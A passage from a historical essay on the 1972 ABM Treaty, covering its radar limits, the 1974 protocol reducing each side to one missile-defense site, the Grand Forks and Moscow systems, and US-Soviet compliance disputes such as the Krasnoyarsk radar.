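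The Joint Chiefs of Staff were particularly opposed to controls on these radars. A mutual veto would have let Moscow block American radars, including ones that had nothing to do with missile defense. But civilian officials at the Pentagon refused to support hard-site defenses without such controls.

In April, Semenov brought a written Soviet compromise, which Smith (1972) reported to Kissinger in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. The Soviets would accept the potential of the smallest ABM radar as the ceiling for other large phased-array radars if the Americans dropped the requirement for prior consultation. Paul Nitze, who had been pursuing the Pentagon's radar proposals in the talks, approved the wording.

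Agreed Statement F contains the result. It bans phased-array radars with a potential above three million, the value assigned to the Missile Site Radar, except where the treaty allows them. Tripling the threshold changed a radar's reach less than it might seem. By the fourth-root rule, a radar at three million can search the same sky to a range only about 32 percent greater than one at one million:

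3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32

Losing the veto mattered more. The American proposal would have required a government to get the other side's consent before building a large radar for any purpose. Statement F let a government decide for itself that a radar fell under an exception and begin construction. In return, the Americans got a firm ceiling, which the State Department assured Nixon would not affect any non-ABM radar the United States was planning.

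### Early warning, space tracking and verification

A ceiling with no exceptions would have ruled out new radars that both governments wanted. Early-warning radars must be powerful enough to detect warheads thousands of kilometers away, while there is still time to respond. The treaty's definition of an ABM radar covers radars that track targets or control interceptors, but not early-warning radars.

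The same radars could still help an ABM system. In July 1970 the American delegation said that the Soviet Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential," because they could detect and track warheads at great distances. It added that the United States would object to any increase in the antiaircraft missiles protecting the radars. The Soviets never joined that statement, and in March 1972 Nixon told the delegation that it did not need to say anything more on the subject.

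Article VI(b) allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its national territory and facing outward. It did not limit their number or power, which made it much looser than the freeze the Americans had first proposed.

This was acceptable because a radar on the Arctic coast that faces north can see missiles coming over the pole but cannot follow a warhead as it falls on a city a thousand kilometers to the south. Interceptors defending that city would need another radar for the final part of the engagement. A radar at the border is also more exposed to attack than one inland, so a defense that relied on it would be fragile. A border radar could still pass early tracking data to interceptors in the interior, and the State Department claimed only that the rule would "minimize the possibility" of such radars helping to defend the interior.

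The requirement to build on national territory also ruled out new early-warning radars in other countries. Existing ones could stay wherever they were.

Nixon told the delegation to withhold final acceptance of Article VI(b) until the two sides had settled how to treat other large phased-array radars. The provisions depended on each other, because a government that could build an unlimited radar in the middle of the country and call it an air-defense radar would gain little by cheating on the rule for early-warning radars.

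Agreed Statement F closed that route but left two others open by exempting radars that track objects in space and radars that serve as national technical means of verification. Both kinds of radar had legitimate uses. The United States and the Soviet Union needed to track satellites, and a radar that follows the other side's missile tests can help check compliance with an arms agreement.

Neither exception limits a radar's strength, location or direction, and the agreed statements don't explain how to distinguish a space-tracking radar from one meant for early warning or missile defense. Satellites and long-range warheads both move through space at several kilometers per second, and a radar that can track one can often track the other. Outside the permitted areas, the same large radar could therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The treaty had largely avoided arguments about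 purpose for launchers by making their legality depend on location.

Under its definition of testing "in an ABM mode," the United States would have counted a radar as tested if it took measurements of a cooperative target, such as its own country's test missile, during reentry, or if it took measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range. This definition helped only partly, because a radar could spend years watching satellites without doing either, then join a missile defense during a breakout.

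The drafters could have required space-tracking radars to point only upward, or asked each side to explain a new radar before starting work. Without such a rule, a government could build a radar first and argue about its purpose later, as the Soviets did with a large inland radar near Krasnoyarsk.

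## The 1974 protocol and what each side did with its one site

When the ABM Treaty took effect on October 3, 1972, it allowed each side two missile defense areas, but the United States had no defense at Washington and the Soviet Union had none at a missile field. Nixon and Brezhnev gave up the rights to those unused areas in a protocol they signed in Moscow on July 3, 1974, which left each side with one area.

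### Why both sides gave up a second area

Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, recounts that in the summer of 1972 the Nixon administration and the Joint Chiefs of Staff favored building the second site, to defend Washington, because that would give the country all the protection the treaty allowed. Congress and much of the public opposed it. The administration quietly dropped the idea, and that year's appropriations contained no money for a Washington site.

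Officials had anticipated this. In January 1970 Walter Slocombe, a member of Kissinger's staff, assessed a Washington site in a memo that Burr summarizes. Slocombe thought the site could stop a small attack and give leaders more time to issue orders in a large one. He favored building it but warned that Congress might refuse to pay, that it would not cover the more populated areas farther north, and that the Safeguard equipment might not be good enough. Others in the government thought the site would be very expensive and have little military use.

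Spinardi found more objections in the Nixon archives. In a large attack, the site would provide only a few extra minutes. An enemy trying to kill American leaders could use a single aircraft, a cruise missile fired from a submarine or a smuggled bomb, none of which an ABM system could stop. A public debate would also draw attention to the government's vulnerability years before the defense was ready. Washington residents were likely to object to interceptors nearby, and everyone else might object to a defense for "politicians and generals but not ordinary people." In January 1971, Kissinger called it a defense "we don't want."

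According to Burr, the Soviets had no interest in building a site at a missile field. They had asked for the right to one during the negotiations, but their missile fields were smaller, so a site would have had less to protect. They may also have doubted the technology, which would have given them little reason to pay for a second site. CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognized that a determined attacker could either send more warheads at once than the system could handle or keep attacking until the interceptors ran out.

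The negotiators could have dealt with the unwanted sites in 1972. The Soviet proposal of early April included a delay of three to five years before the Americans could build at Washington or the Soviets at their second missile field. On the flight back from Lapland, Kishilov and Grinevsky again suggested deferring the second sites. Gerard Smith and other Americans supported the idea, but the Pentagon objected, and the treaty allowed each side two sites with no delay.

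A deferral would have been a much weaker limit than the protocol, which had no expiry date of its own. Under a deferral, both governments would have regained the right to a second site by 1977 at the latest, and each would have had to plan for the other using it. In 1974 Nixon accepted a bigger concession than the one the Pentagon had resisted two years earlier, but by then Congress had left him very little to give up.

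### What the protocol says

The 1974 protocol, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1977), has four short articles. Article I limits each side "at any one time to a single area" out of the two that the 1972 treaty had allowed. The United States could not deploy ABM components around Washington, and the Soviet Union could not deploy them at a missile field. The 1972 treaty had already ruled out the unfinished site at Malmstrom, which left the United States with Grand Forks.

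Article III of the protocol kept the treaty's other rules in place, so each side's maximum fell from 200 deployed interceptors to 100. The requirement to keep a side's two areas 1,300 km apart no longer mattered, since neither side could have two.

The protocol's only flexibility was in Article II, which let each government switch once to the other type of area. The United States could move from Grand Forks to Washington, and the Soviet Union from Moscow to a missile field. A government that switched had to dismantle or destroy its old system under procedures agreed in the Standing Consultative Commission, the US-Soviet body that handled such matters. It also had to notify the other side before starting construction, and could do so only in a year when the treaty was due for review. The first of these years ran from October 3, 1977, to October 2, 1978, and another began every five years after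 that.

NZPA-Reuter's *Moscow arms pact limited in scope* wrongly reported at the time that the two sides could move their systems once every five years. Each side could move only once, and the five-year interval governed when it could announce that move.

The conditions made exchanging sites slow and unattractive. The treaty counted components under construction, so a government that started building in the new area while its old system still stood would have been deploying in two areas at once. On a plain reading, it had to go without a defense while it built the new site. Bob Gamboa, an employee of the contractor Western Electric, recalls in *MSR Deactivation* that Grand Forks took about five years to build.

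If an American president had decided in November 1978 to defend Washington instead of Grand Forks, he would have had to wait until October 1982 to give notice, because the first notice period had closed a month earlier. With five years of construction, the new site would have begun operating in late 1987, nine years after the decision, and the Soviets would have had formal notice for more than half of that time. These delays meant that a government could not use the exchange right as cover for a quick breakout, or easily use it to respond to a sudden change in the threat.

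Five notice periods opened and closed before the treaty ended in 2002. Neither government used its right.

Ratification took almost two years. According to the dates given with the text of the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974), the Senate consented on November 10, 1975, President Gerald Ford ratified the protocol on March 19, 1976, and it entered into force on May 24, 1976. The only American site opened and closed between the protocol's signature and its entry into force.

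### Grand Forks

The site, officially the Stanley R. Mickelsen Safeguard Complex, had its main base near Nekoma, North Dakota. Crews loaded interceptors and their nuclear warheads into silos there and at several outlying Sprint sites. The complex went on duty on April 1, 1975, with 28 Sprint and 8 Spartan interceptors, according to the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *50 Years Later* (2025). It was the first working U.S. defense against long-range missiles.

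The site became fully operational on October 1, 1975, with 70 Sprints and 30 Spartans, the 100 interceptors the treaty allowed. Delays did not cause the project's failure. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) notes that the Army met, to the day, a target it had set four years before.

In February 1974, five months before the protocol, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told Congress that Safeguard would run at full capacity for only a year, after which the Army would keep it going part-time. On October 2, 1975, the day after the site reached full strength, the House voted to deactivate it. The Senate agreed in November, the same month it consented to the protocol, but allowed the long-range radar to keep running. The Army's summary dates Congress's final decision to February 1976.

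At 2:58 p.m. on February 10, 1976, operators shut down the computers that ran the Missile Site Radar. Noel Laxdal, one of the operators, remembered the building going silent and the crew wondering whether someone would change their mind and tell them to turn everything back on.

Counting from April 1, 1975, the site had interceptors on duty for 315 days, the last 132 of them at full strength. Many people believe it ran for only one day, probably because the House vote came a day after the site reached full operation, but the site kept running after the vote.

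That was still a short life for the money. By the account in *MSR Deactivation*, the Safeguard program had cost $5.7 billion since 1969, or about $32 billion in 2024 dollars. Spinardi puts the cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars, which is a larger sum once inflation is taken into account. Even the lower figure comes to about $18 million, in the money of the time, for each day that the site was on duty:

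$5.7 billion ÷ 315 days ≈ $18 million per day

Some of that money went to research and to sites that the Army never finished, so the total overstates what Grand Forks alone cost. Most of it had already been spent by the time Congress voted, so closing the site could save only the cost of running it.

Congress closed it anyway for two main reasons. The Pentagon had confirmed in testimony to the House Appropriations Committee that a Soviet attack could overwhelm Safeguard, and the treaty barred any further sites. Spinardi argues that even committed supporters of missile defense found the expense hard to justify once Grand Forks had to remain the only site, because they had valued it as the first part of a larger system. In 1969, some of Safeguard's opponents had feared that building one site would create unstoppable pressure to build more.

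Supporters could still say that Safeguard had justified its cost by helping in the arms negotiations. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, visited the site in September 1972, and Lang reports that he called the system a "catalyst" for the arms agreements. When asked whether it was an adequate defense, he replied that it was "a magnificent engineering accomplishment."

The Army removed all the missiles by the middle of 1976 but kept the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which it modified to warn of an attack early and assess the attack's size. Detecting warheads at long range is useful even to a country that cannot shoot them down. The radar stood close to the Canadian border and faced north, which roughly fit the treaty's rules on where early-warning radars could be placed.

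Keeping it gave the United States only a small head start on any future ABM system, because the Army had shut down the Missile Site Radar that the interceptors needed. The United States kept its legal right to the area, since the protocol doesn't cancel a right that a government stops using. It could have put 100 interceptors back at Grand Forks at any time without giving notice under the exchange rules. Meanwhile, the Army continued missile defense research to keep that kind of option open.

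### Moscow

The Soviets kept their site, and Russia still has it. Podvig (2017) writes in *Missile defense in Russia* that the Soviets finished deploying the first Moscow system, the A-35, in the early 1970s. They stopped at 64 launchers, 36 fewer than the treaty allowed. An improved version, the A-35M, went on duty in 1979.

For years, nobody outside the Soviet government knew how well its designers thought the system worked. American planners had an interest in assuming it worked well, since that helped justify more warheads. According to a 1985 Soviet memo, the A-35M could intercept a single ballistic missile, and only from some directions. It could also handle up to six Pershing 2 missiles, a shorter-range American weapon based in West Germany. *Very modest expectations* (Podvig, 2012) includes a translation of the memo, which comes from the papers of an official named Katayev.

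Its replacement, the A-135, was supposed to stop one or two modern ICBMs, or up to 35 Pershing 2s. Podvig thinks a "missile" in these estimates probably meant one warhead surrounded by decoys, or perhaps a few warheads arriving close together. The United States had planned about 2,100 warheads for its Minuteman force alone.

The A-135 was also late. The Soviets planned to complete it in 1987, but tests of a prototype that year went so badly that the Ministry of Defense sent it back to the manufacturers. The system went through more tests in 1989, began trial operation in 1990 and entered combat duty only in 1995. By then a 1987 treaty had eliminated the Pershing 2s, the missiles it was best suited to stop.

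| Moscow system | On duty | Launchers | Soviet estimate in 1985 of what it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-35, later A-35M | Early 1970s, improved version from 1979 | 64 | One long-range missile, from some directions |
| A-135 with both interceptors | 1995 | 100 | One or two long-range missiles |
| A-135 with short-range interceptors only | Since about 2006 | 68 | – |
| A-235 | No sign of service by May 2026 | – | 8 to 12 warheads with decoys |

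The 100 launchers in 1995 were 68 for a short-range interceptor, which NATO calls Gazelle, and 32 for a long-range one, which it calls Gorgon. Podvig's 2017 paper lists only 16 Gorgon launchers, which would make the total 84. The figure of 32 is more likely to be right, because it appears in two lists updated for 2026 and brings the total to exactly the treaty's limit, as at Grand Forks.

Russia withdrew the Gorgons by about 2006, after the treaty had ended. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists 68 Gazelles still in service. *Early warning*, a status page also current for 2026, places them at five sites: 16 each at Lytkarino and Skhodnya, and 12 each at Sofrino, Korolev and Vnukovo. All five are in or near the Moscow suburbs. The Don-2N, a large radar at Sofrino, controls the interceptors.

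The Gazelle is designed to carry a nuclear warhead of about 10 kilotons, but the Bulletin estimates that Russia normally keeps the warheads in central storage. Crews would have to install them during a crisis, so the system could not respond properly to a surprise attack. Podvig infers from this that the Russian military has little confidence in the system. The radars may be more valuable, since Russia uses them every day to track satellites and watch for missile launches.

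A further replacement, the A-235, has been in development on and off since 1975. Russia expected it to enter service by the end of 2025, but as of May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had seen no sign that it had. Defence24's *Anti-aircraft fog of war around Moscow* describes the system as still in testing. Khomenko's *Inside Moscow's A-135 Missile Shield, a Soviet-Era System Armed With Nuclear Interceptors* dates the last publicly known test launch of the A-235's new interceptor, Nudol, to 2024.

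### Did the protocol restrain anyone?

Spinardi describes the protocol as "formalising the de facto situation," and the order of events mostly supports him. Congress had refused to pay for a Washington site in 1972, and the Soviets had not begun one at a missile field. Schlesinger had already announced that Grand Forks would have only one year at full capacity. Operators shut down the American site more than three months before the protocol entered into force in May 1976, so the United States never ran an ABM site under the one-site limit. The Soviets stayed well below 100 launchers for roughly two decades. Both governments were doing less than the limit allowed, so it probably was not what held them back.

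The opposing argument is that the protocol constrained later decisions. Congress could have reversed its refusal in the next budget, and a Soviet leadership with no interest in defending silos in 1974 could have changed its mind by 1984. The protocol turned those temporary decisions into a legal commitment. After 1976, an administration that wanted to defend Washington needed support from Congress, had to wait for a review year, and had to give up its rights at Grand Forks.

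Some evidence suggests that the Soviets did change their minds. The 1985 memo lists a project called Sambo to protect ICBM silos, apparently by firing a mass of metal rods at an approaching warhead, and another called S-550 to protect especially valuable single targets. According to the memo, all Soviet missile defense work complied with the treaty except these two projects, which could not legally be deployed. A plan approved in 1978 went further. It envisioned a system called A-1035 to protect the country's main administrative and military centers, which could hardly all have fit inside one circle around Moscow.

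So by the 1980s the Soviets were working on silo defense, which they had agreed to give up. They deployed none of these systems, but that does not prove that the one-site rule stopped them. Sambo disappeared from the documents in 1986, and a similar project, Mozyr, took its place and may have intercepted a warhead in a test in the late 1980s. Work on the S-550 seems to have ended after 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Technical trouble and lack of money could by themselves explain all of this. Sambo might also have been illegal under the original two-site version of the treaty, which permitted only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The memo does show that Soviet officials checked their projects against the rules and were willing to develop systems that the rules would not let them deploy.

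There is better evidence that the 1972 treaty restrained the two sides than that the protocol did. The treaty ended the American plan for up to 12 sites, which removed the main argument for keeping the first one. The National Security Archive credits the treaty with preventing a race in missile defenses but thinks it reduced the competition in offensive weapons only marginally, if at all. The protocol then removed one unbuilt site from each side and made it slow for either side to change course. That was probably worth having, and each side gave up little for it. At the same summit, Nixon and Brezhnev failed to agree on a replacement for the 1972 freeze on offensive missiles, which both countries were still building.

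## How compliance was checked and what the disputes showed

The ABM Treaty gave neither side a right to inspect launch sites, radars or factories on the ground. Under Article XII, each government instead checked the other's compliance with its own national technical means, mostly satellites, which it had to use in keeping with international law. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them.

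Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission from 1973 to 1976, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the Soviets regarded secrecy as a national asset. By his account, in 1964 they rejected an American proposal to freeze strategic forces, officially because it required extensive inspections, and from about 1966 American planners focused on limiting launchers instead of missiles because launchers were easier to see from above.

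The Department of State told Nixon that the rule against interference would prohibit tampering with a satellite in orbit. One scare came in 1975, when American analysts investigated whether the Soviets had blinded some satellites. They concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines.

Concealment caused more trouble, because satellite photos could show a cover but not why it was there. The treaty banned only deliberate concealment and let each side keep its existing construction and assembly practices, so factory work already done indoors could stay indoors. The 1972 freeze on offensive missiles contained the same rule. From 1973, American crews modernizing Minuteman silos worked under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square meters). The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, and the Soviets called them concealment. The United States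 cut their size almost in half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. In early 1977, the Soviets hung a large net over a missile launcher at a test range and insisted that the rule did not apply. They later took the net down but, like the Americans, did not concede the legal point.

### How a question moved through the Commission

Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous," agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, and discuss amendments. According to the fact sheet *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the Commission held its first session in May 1973 and met in Geneva at least twice a year. A commissioner and a deputy led each side. The Commission had no judge and no vote, so it could not rule that either side had violated the treaty.

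A U.S. compliance question began when American intelligence analysts saw something that might break a rule. A working group from several agencies reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to raise the matter. The U.S. delegation then had to decide how much to reveal. If it described a Soviet launcher too precisely, the Soviets would learn how good American surveillance was and could hide the next one better. A senior intelligence officer accompanied the delegation to advise on this.

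In Geneva, the American commissioner raised compliance questions, with advance notice where possible, and the Soviets could reply in the meeting or between sessions. Both sides could volunteer information, but neither had to. Most questions ended when the activity stopped, an explanation satisfied the side that had asked, or the two governments wrote a more exact rule.

The Commission spent its first sessions mainly on dismantling procedures. The Americans raised their first compliance questions at a special session in early 1975. By 1979, according to Graybeal, the Americans had raised eight questions and the Soviets five, covering both the ABM Treaty and the freeze on offensive missiles.

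The regulations kept the Commission's proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them, though Graybeal said this gave neither of them a veto over what his government chose to release. He thought privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before the public took it for a violation. It also meant the public heard little except leaks and accusations. Laird, by then out of office, accused Moscow of cheating in *Reader's Digest*. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* describes an 18-page report that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to the Senate at about the same time. According to the report, the Soviets had exploited loopholes but had committed no clear-cut violations.

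### Dismantling what the treaty did not allow

Article VIII required each side to destroy or dismantle any ABM components that the treaty prohibited, under agreed procedures and in the shortest agreed time. The largest case was the American Safeguard site near Malmstrom, Montana. Hallsell, in *A "Museum of Government Folly"*, recounts that crews had built about a tenth of the site when the Defense Department ordered them to stop on May 27, 1972, the day after the signing. The Army ended the construction contracts on October 5, two days after the treaty took effect, and awarded contracts to clear the site in September 1973. Dismantling was complete by May 1, 1974.

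The agreed procedures, which the Commission had been negotiating while the contractors worked, took effect two months later, on July 3. In late 1974 the Americans notified the Soviets that the job was done. The Soviets later asked about one detail of how the crews had dismantled the radar. American delegates went through the work with them and showed them photographs of the site before and after, which apparently settled the question.

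The Soviets had the same problem with launchers at their test range. The treaty allowed 15, and they dismantled the extra ones soon after signing it. Once the 1974 procedures took effect, the Soviets reported that they had followed them, but American intelligence could see that several launchers did not fully meet the new requirements. These launchers no longer worked, and reactivating them would have had no strategic value, but the United States complained to show that it expected accurate reports.

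Both governments had dismantled equipment before agreeing on what counted as dismantling. The disputes were trivial, but they show how closely each side could inspect a fixed site from orbit. Graybeal thought the Americans sometimes inspected too closely. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that checking every detail of nearly dismantled missile silos diverted intelligence resources from more urgent problems.

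A more serious disagreement was over where the Soviet test ranges were. In 1972 the Americans had listed Sary Shagan as the only Soviet ABM range, and the Soviets had declined to confirm or correct the list. In October 1975 the Soviets installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where the warheads from their missile tests landed. If Kamchatka was not an ABM test range, the radar violated the treaty.

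The Soviets replied that a range with radars had existed on Kamchatka in 1972, and an older ABM radar on the peninsula supported this claim. After further exchanges, the Soviets acknowledged that Sary Shagan and Kamchatka were their only ABM test ranges, and the two sides clarified how either could establish another. Satellites had found the newer radar, but the two governments had never agreed on a list of the places where it would be legal.

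### The radar parts at Gomel

In early 1987 the Soviets took apart some ABM radars at Sary Shagan, of the types NATO called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop. Later that year American intelligence found pieces of them at an electronics plant near Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, which was neither a test range nor a permitted deployment area. The Soviets said they would use the parts in the civilian economy.

The Reagan administration publicly called this an illegal deployment before anyone had visited the plant. Although the treaty did not require it, the Soviets then let an American team inspect the equipment in December 1987. The team reportedly found the radars disassembled, as the Soviets had said.

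Washington kept to its position and set out its argument in the instructions for the 1988 review of the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *National Security Decision Directive 313*. Under a 1978 agreement in the Commission, any radar of a type that had been "tested in an ABM mode" counted as an ABM radar, regardless of its location or purpose. The Soviets had also built a base for the Flat Twin at Gomel, which the Americans considered the start of deployment. In Washington's view, it did not matter whether the radar worked. Graybeal, by then a private expert, disagreed. He compared the case to sending an American test radar back to its manufacturer and taking it apart there.

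Graybeal's comparison seems a fair judgment of the danger, since nobody thought the Soviets were setting up a missile defense at Gomel. But the United States had reason to be strict, because the treaty counted unfinished components, and an exception for disassembled radars would have let a government spread them around the country and assemble them later.

American intelligence noticed within months that the Soviets had moved parts dismantled at Sary Shagan. The Soviets offered in October 1988 to destroy the parts and did so that winter, about two years after the dismantling.

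### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American analysts found a phased-array radar under construction in central Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. Its transmitting antenna, about 30 by 40 meters, and its receiving antenna, about 80 by 80, were in separate buildings. A radar that large would almost certainly exceed the treaty's limit on radar potential, so it was legal only under one of the exceptions. The exception for early warning did not apply, because the radar stood far inland and did not face outward.

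| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1983 | American officials first raise the radar with the Soviets |
| Autumn 1983 | The United States takes it to the Commission, and the Soviets say the radar is for tracking objects in space |
| October 1985 | The Soviets offer to stop construction if the United States gives up new radars in Greenland and Britain |
| September 1987 | An American congressional team visits the site |
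| October 1987 | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halts construction |
| July 1988 | The Soviets offer to remove the equipment but keep the buildings, if the United States accepts a strict reading of the treaty's limits on testing |
| September 1989 | The Soviets agree to dismantle the whole radar without conditions |
| October 1989 | Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admits that it violated the treaty |

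The delay between the start of construction and its detection is the hardest part to measure. Construction probably began before 1983, the date some accounts give, because the Heritage Foundation reported in August 1983 that photographs from a routine satellite sweep already showed an "immense" radar. A 1983 start would make the delay a few months at most, but if the Soviets had needed a year or two to get that far, American intelligence had missed the work for that long.

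The delay did little harm because the radar was far from working. When Gorbachev stopped construction, more than four years after the discovery, the buildings were still empty shells. The Americans therefore had at least four years of warning, and would have had more if construction had continued.

Resolving the dispute took much longer than finding the radar. Construction stopped four years and three months after July 1983, and an admission came two years after that. Demolition came later still. The American government reported in February 1990 that it had not begun, though some accounts date it to 1989.

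The exception for space-tracking radars was one reason for the delay, since it gave the Soviets a legal explanation that the Americans had to refute from the radar's shape and position. According to the 1988 instructions in Foreign Relations of the United States, the antenna pointed toward the horizon, which suits missile warning better than satellite tracking. The radar could not observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, and it could track satellites in medium and high orbits only occasionally. It resembled radars the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars. It also filled a large gap in their warning coverage to the northeast, facing across some 4,600 km of Soviet territory.

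The gap explains the location. The designers had recommended two legal sites, at Norilsk and Yakutsk. The Soviet defense ministry overruled them to save money, because one inland radar could replace two farther out and would be close to railways and electric power. The Soviets therefore broke the rule on location to get a cheaper warning system.

The Krasnoyarsk radar would have been a poor one for missile defense. The congressional team found ordinary windows, no protection against nuclear blast, and a reliance on outside power. Its low frequency also meant that nuclear explosions could easily blind it. But to establish a violation, the Americans only had to show that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place, not that it was meant for missile defense.

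The Krasnoyarsk dispute also became tied to Soviet objections to American plans to put phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, where the United States had older early-warning radars. The treaty banned new early-warning radars abroad. The Americans argued that it protected the existing locations, including any new equipment installed there. This reading was arguable, but it depended on calling a new radar a modernization. The Americans rejected every proposal to trade these radars for Krasnoyarsk.

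Meanwhile the Commission had lost influence. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the Commission's role between 1981 and 1985. In 1988 the administration instructed American delegates to avoid technical discussions and saw no need for the Commission to hold its usual second session that year. Better relations in Geneva might have shortened the dispute, but the Soviets would still have had to decide for themselves to give up an expensive radar.

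The Americans pressed them hard to do so. They said they could not conclude any new treaty on offensive weapons or defenses while the radar stood, and they threatened to declare it a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify a response under international law. They demanded that the Soviets demolish both buildings and blow up the foundations, because removing only the electronics would have left the part that took longest to build in place, ready for new equipment. This was stricter than what the U.S. Army had done near Ledger, Montana, where it left the concrete of an unfinished radar standing. Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West probably mattered as much as any of these demands.

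### Why fixed sites were easier to check

Fixed ABM sites had six properties that helped the other side check them. For each property, there is a case where it helped and another where it was missing or fell short.

| Property | Where it helped | Where it was missing or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Large size | A routine satellite sweep picked up the Krasnoyarsk radar | Interceptors fit inside ordinary buildings |
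| Immobility | The Krasnoyarsk radar stayed put through six years of argument | The Soviets moved a Flat Twin from Sary Shagan to Kamchatka within months |
| Slow construction | The Krasnoyarsk radar was unfinished four years after its discovery | Crews could build a newer type of Soviet ABM site in about half a year |
| Few legitimate copies | Only eight other Soviet radars resembled Krasnoyarsk, and all stood near the border | The Soviets had about 1,100 launchers for one air-defense missile alone |
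| Recognizable purpose | The antenna's direction pointed to early warning | Soviet command bunkers looked like new missile silos |
| Location itself as the violation | The Malmstrom site was illegal whatever its purpose | The two sides disagreed over whether parts at Gomel were "deployed" |

Slow construction gave the other side time, but only if it noticed the work early enough:

warning left = construction time − detection delay

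*Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions* (Staples 1987), a draft that the American arms control agency circulated for comment, estimates that a new ABM radar would take at least three to five years to build and bring into operation, and a launch complex two to five. If analysts needed a year to notice a radar that takes three years to build, they would still have two years of warning. If a site took six months to build, they would find it six months after it was finished.

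The Flat Twin radar and the newer ABM system it belonged to raised this worry. In 1979 the State Department told the Senate that the system was not mobile, because crews could not readily move or hide its components. It also said that crews could put up one of the system's radars in months. A nationwide defense would still have taken years to build, because the Soviets would have needed many sites. The time needed to build one site therefore understates how long a breakout would take, but it shows how quickly a small violation could appear.

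Analysts could examine each suspicious radar separately because there were few legitimate ones like it. The family had nine large radars, so analysts could plot where each one was and which way it faced, and see that Krasnoyarsk was the exception. They could not have done that if hundreds of similar radars had been scattered across the country for civilian use.

In 1973 the United States saw the Soviets digging what looked like extra missile silos, which the freeze on offensive missiles prohibited. The Soviets said the silos would be command bunkers holding launch-control equipment. American analysts eventually agreed, but the government did not close the question until 1977. The holes alone did not prove a violation, because the same kind of hole was legal if it held launch-control equipment and illegal if it held a missile.

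A rule about location avoids that problem only if it has few exceptions. The ABM Treaty had almost none for launchers, and neither side ever accused the other of secretly building a third launch site. But it had several for large radars, and the longest dispute in the treaty's history was about one of those exceptions.

### What stayed hard to check

Article VI(a) was meant to keep air-defense missiles from becoming an unofficial ABM system. It banned giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles and testing them "in an ABM mode." Both sides could legally own thousands of air-defense launchers and put them anywhere, so the launchers' location didn't show whether a side was complying. Compliance depended on the weapons' performance, which depended on software, radar quality and interceptor speed.

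The Soviet SA-12 could legally shoot down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Staples wrote that the United States could not tell whether it could also stop a long-range missile, because that depended on design features the United States could not observe. Testing offered a partial check, since a military cannot rely much on a weapon it has never tested against its real target. The Soviets had tested the SA-12 against a target with a range of about 900 km, and an ICBM warhead would have been much faster. Graybeal had made a similar point about cheating in general, that hiding a program usually means delaying it or testing it badly.

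But the two sides first had to agree on what an ABM test was. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar, part of an older air-defense system, had tracked long-range missiles as they fell toward a Soviet ABM test range. Graybeal ranked this as the most important compliance question of his time. The Soviets might have been upgrading the system, or just using the radar to measure test flights, which the treaty allowed. The Americans raised the issue in early 1975. The Soviets denied any violation, and the tracking stopped soon afterward.

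The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant until November 1978. Under that agreement, a radar had been tested in an ABM mode if it had guided an ABM interceptor. Tracking a strategic missile counted only if an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. In June 1985 the two sides added limits on running air-defense equipment while strategic missiles or ABM interceptors were in flight at a test range. The United States still objected to other cases, such as Soviet ABM radars operating while air-defense missiles were being launched. In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the 1978 definition, but still accused the Soviets of a probable violation under the definition that the United States had announced on its own in 1972.

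Graybeal doubted the value of exact definitions. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a numerical limit on testing could lead the other side to design around it, while general language left more room to challenge suspicious behavior. But general language also leaves the accused side more room to deny the charge. The SA-5 case partly supports his view, since the Soviets stopped the activity years before the two sides agreed on a definition.

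The parties never agreed on what "rapid" meant in the ban on rapid reloading. The Soviets reloaded an ABM launcher at Sary Shagan in "much less than a day," according to the 1988 instructions to American delegates, and press reports put the time at about two hours. The delegates were to raise this as a concern but not to respond to the Soviet definition of "rapid" or discuss an American one. By 1990 the United States had seen no such reloading since 1983 and had largely dropped the matter.

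Stored interceptors, which the treaty did not limit, were the hardest to observe. Analysts could only watch for signs of mass production. In 1988 the Defense Department reported no evidence that the Soviets were making more interceptors than the Moscow system needed.

### The charge that the Soviets were preparing a nationwide defense

The Reagan administration's most serious accusation was that the "totality" of Soviet activity suggested Moscow might be preparing to defend the whole country, which Article I prohibited. The evidence came from many of these disputes and included the new network of large radars, the SA-12, the reloading, the quickly assembled radars, the simultaneous operation of ABM and air-defense equipment, and the parts at Gomel. Each might have an innocent explanation, but the critics argued that together they looked like pieces of a system, and that a government that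 waited for proof might act too late.

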